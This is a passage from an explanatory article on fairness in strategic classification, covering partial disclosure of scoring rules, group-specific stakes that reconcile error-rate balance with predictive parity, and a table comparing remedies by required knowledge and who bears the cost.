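In simulations with up to 40 rounds of applications, partial disclosure produced smaller differences in acceptance rates between groups than full disclosure. This seems to be partly because people don't know the full scoring rule. With the slowest learning rate tested in one set of simulations, the difference in acceptance rates rose from 0.170 after five rounds to 0.188 after forty, and the measure of qualified people accepted rose from 0.545 to 0.573. People may learn less in practice, since few apply for college or a mortgage even five times.

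### Different stakes for the same decision

The remedies so far mostly take people's true quality as given. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* instead considers changing how many people in each group become qualified. It starts from a known conflict between *error-rate balance*, which requires equal true and false positive rates across groups, and *predictive parity*, which requires accepted people in each group to be equally likely to be qualified. An imperfect rule generally can't meet both standards when the groups have different shares of qualified people.

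Suppose a rule accepts 80% of qualified people and 20% of unqualified people in both groups. If 60% of the lower-cost group is qualified, 86% of its accepted members are qualified. If 30% of the higher-cost group is qualified, 63% of its accepted members are.

Suppose people can choose whether to become qualified, and doing so raises their chance of acceptance by 0.6. If acceptance is worth 1, they become qualified when it costs them less than 0.6. If costs are evenly spread from 0 to 1 in the lower-cost group and from 0 to 2 in the higher-cost group, 60% of the first group and 30% of the second become qualified, as above. Doubling the value of acceptance for the higher-cost group raises its share to 60%, and the rule then meets both standards. When the rule's error rates differ between groups, the paper's method first equalizes them by adding randomness to decisions.

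The drawback is that the same decision has different consequences for different people. The paper notes that institutions already do this with means-tested benefits and income-based fines. It also shows that unequal stakes are not always necessary, because equal stakes are sometimes compatible with both standards.

Rewards and penalties produce the same behaviour but leave people with very different outcomes. If acceptance brings a reward, doubling it raises the higher-cost group's average benefit after costs from 0.29 to 0.76. If rejection brings a fine, doubling it lowers that average from −0.71 to −1.24. The regulator would then have equalised the statistics by fining people more heavily because they find it harder to comply.

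Raising the stakes also makes sense only if people really improve. In the running example, the higher-cost group would gain the same 0.75 points as the other group if each point were worth 2.25 times as much to its members. They would then spend 0.844 each, five times as much as before. If their changes were all gaming, that money and effort would only equalize the scores.

### What each remedy requires

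The remedies differ in what the decision-maker has to know, whether it needs each applicant's group when it decides, and who pays.

| Remedy | What the decision-maker must know | Uses group in decisions | Who bears the main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subtract each group's gain | Average gain in each group | Yes | People with unusual costs for their group, and people who don't respond |
| Move weight between features | Which features have the most unequal costs | No | The decision-maker, through lost accuracy |
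| Lower the stakes | Nothing about costs | No | Applicants, who gain less from the score |
| Equalize acceptance rates with a stricter mark | Group membership in past data | No | Qualified people just below the new mark |
| Limit the gap in burden | Each group's costs and who is qualified | Not with a single mark | The decision-maker, which accepts more unqualified people |
| Protect the group with the most errors | Each group's costs and who is qualified | No | People in other groups whom the rule now misjudges |
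| Draw the mark at random | How far people will go to pass | Only to equalize groups | Qualified people who face a high mark |
| Set different stakes for each group | Each group's costs and the rule's error rates | Yes | Whoever pays the larger rewards, or the people who face the larger fines |

In the running example, only two remedies, subtracting each group's gain and setting different stakes, can close the score gap completely while people still respond. Both require treating the groups differently. Most of the other remedies need information about costs that decision-makers rarely have and, as the Kenyan experiment showed, can't easily guess.

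Another option is to lower the higher-cost group's costs, for instance by giving free test preparation to students who can't afford it. This needs no change to the scoring rule, and students may also learn something from the preparation. But a college that expects better-prepared applicants may raise its cutoff. The subsidies studied by Hu and colleagues left both groups worse off in this way.
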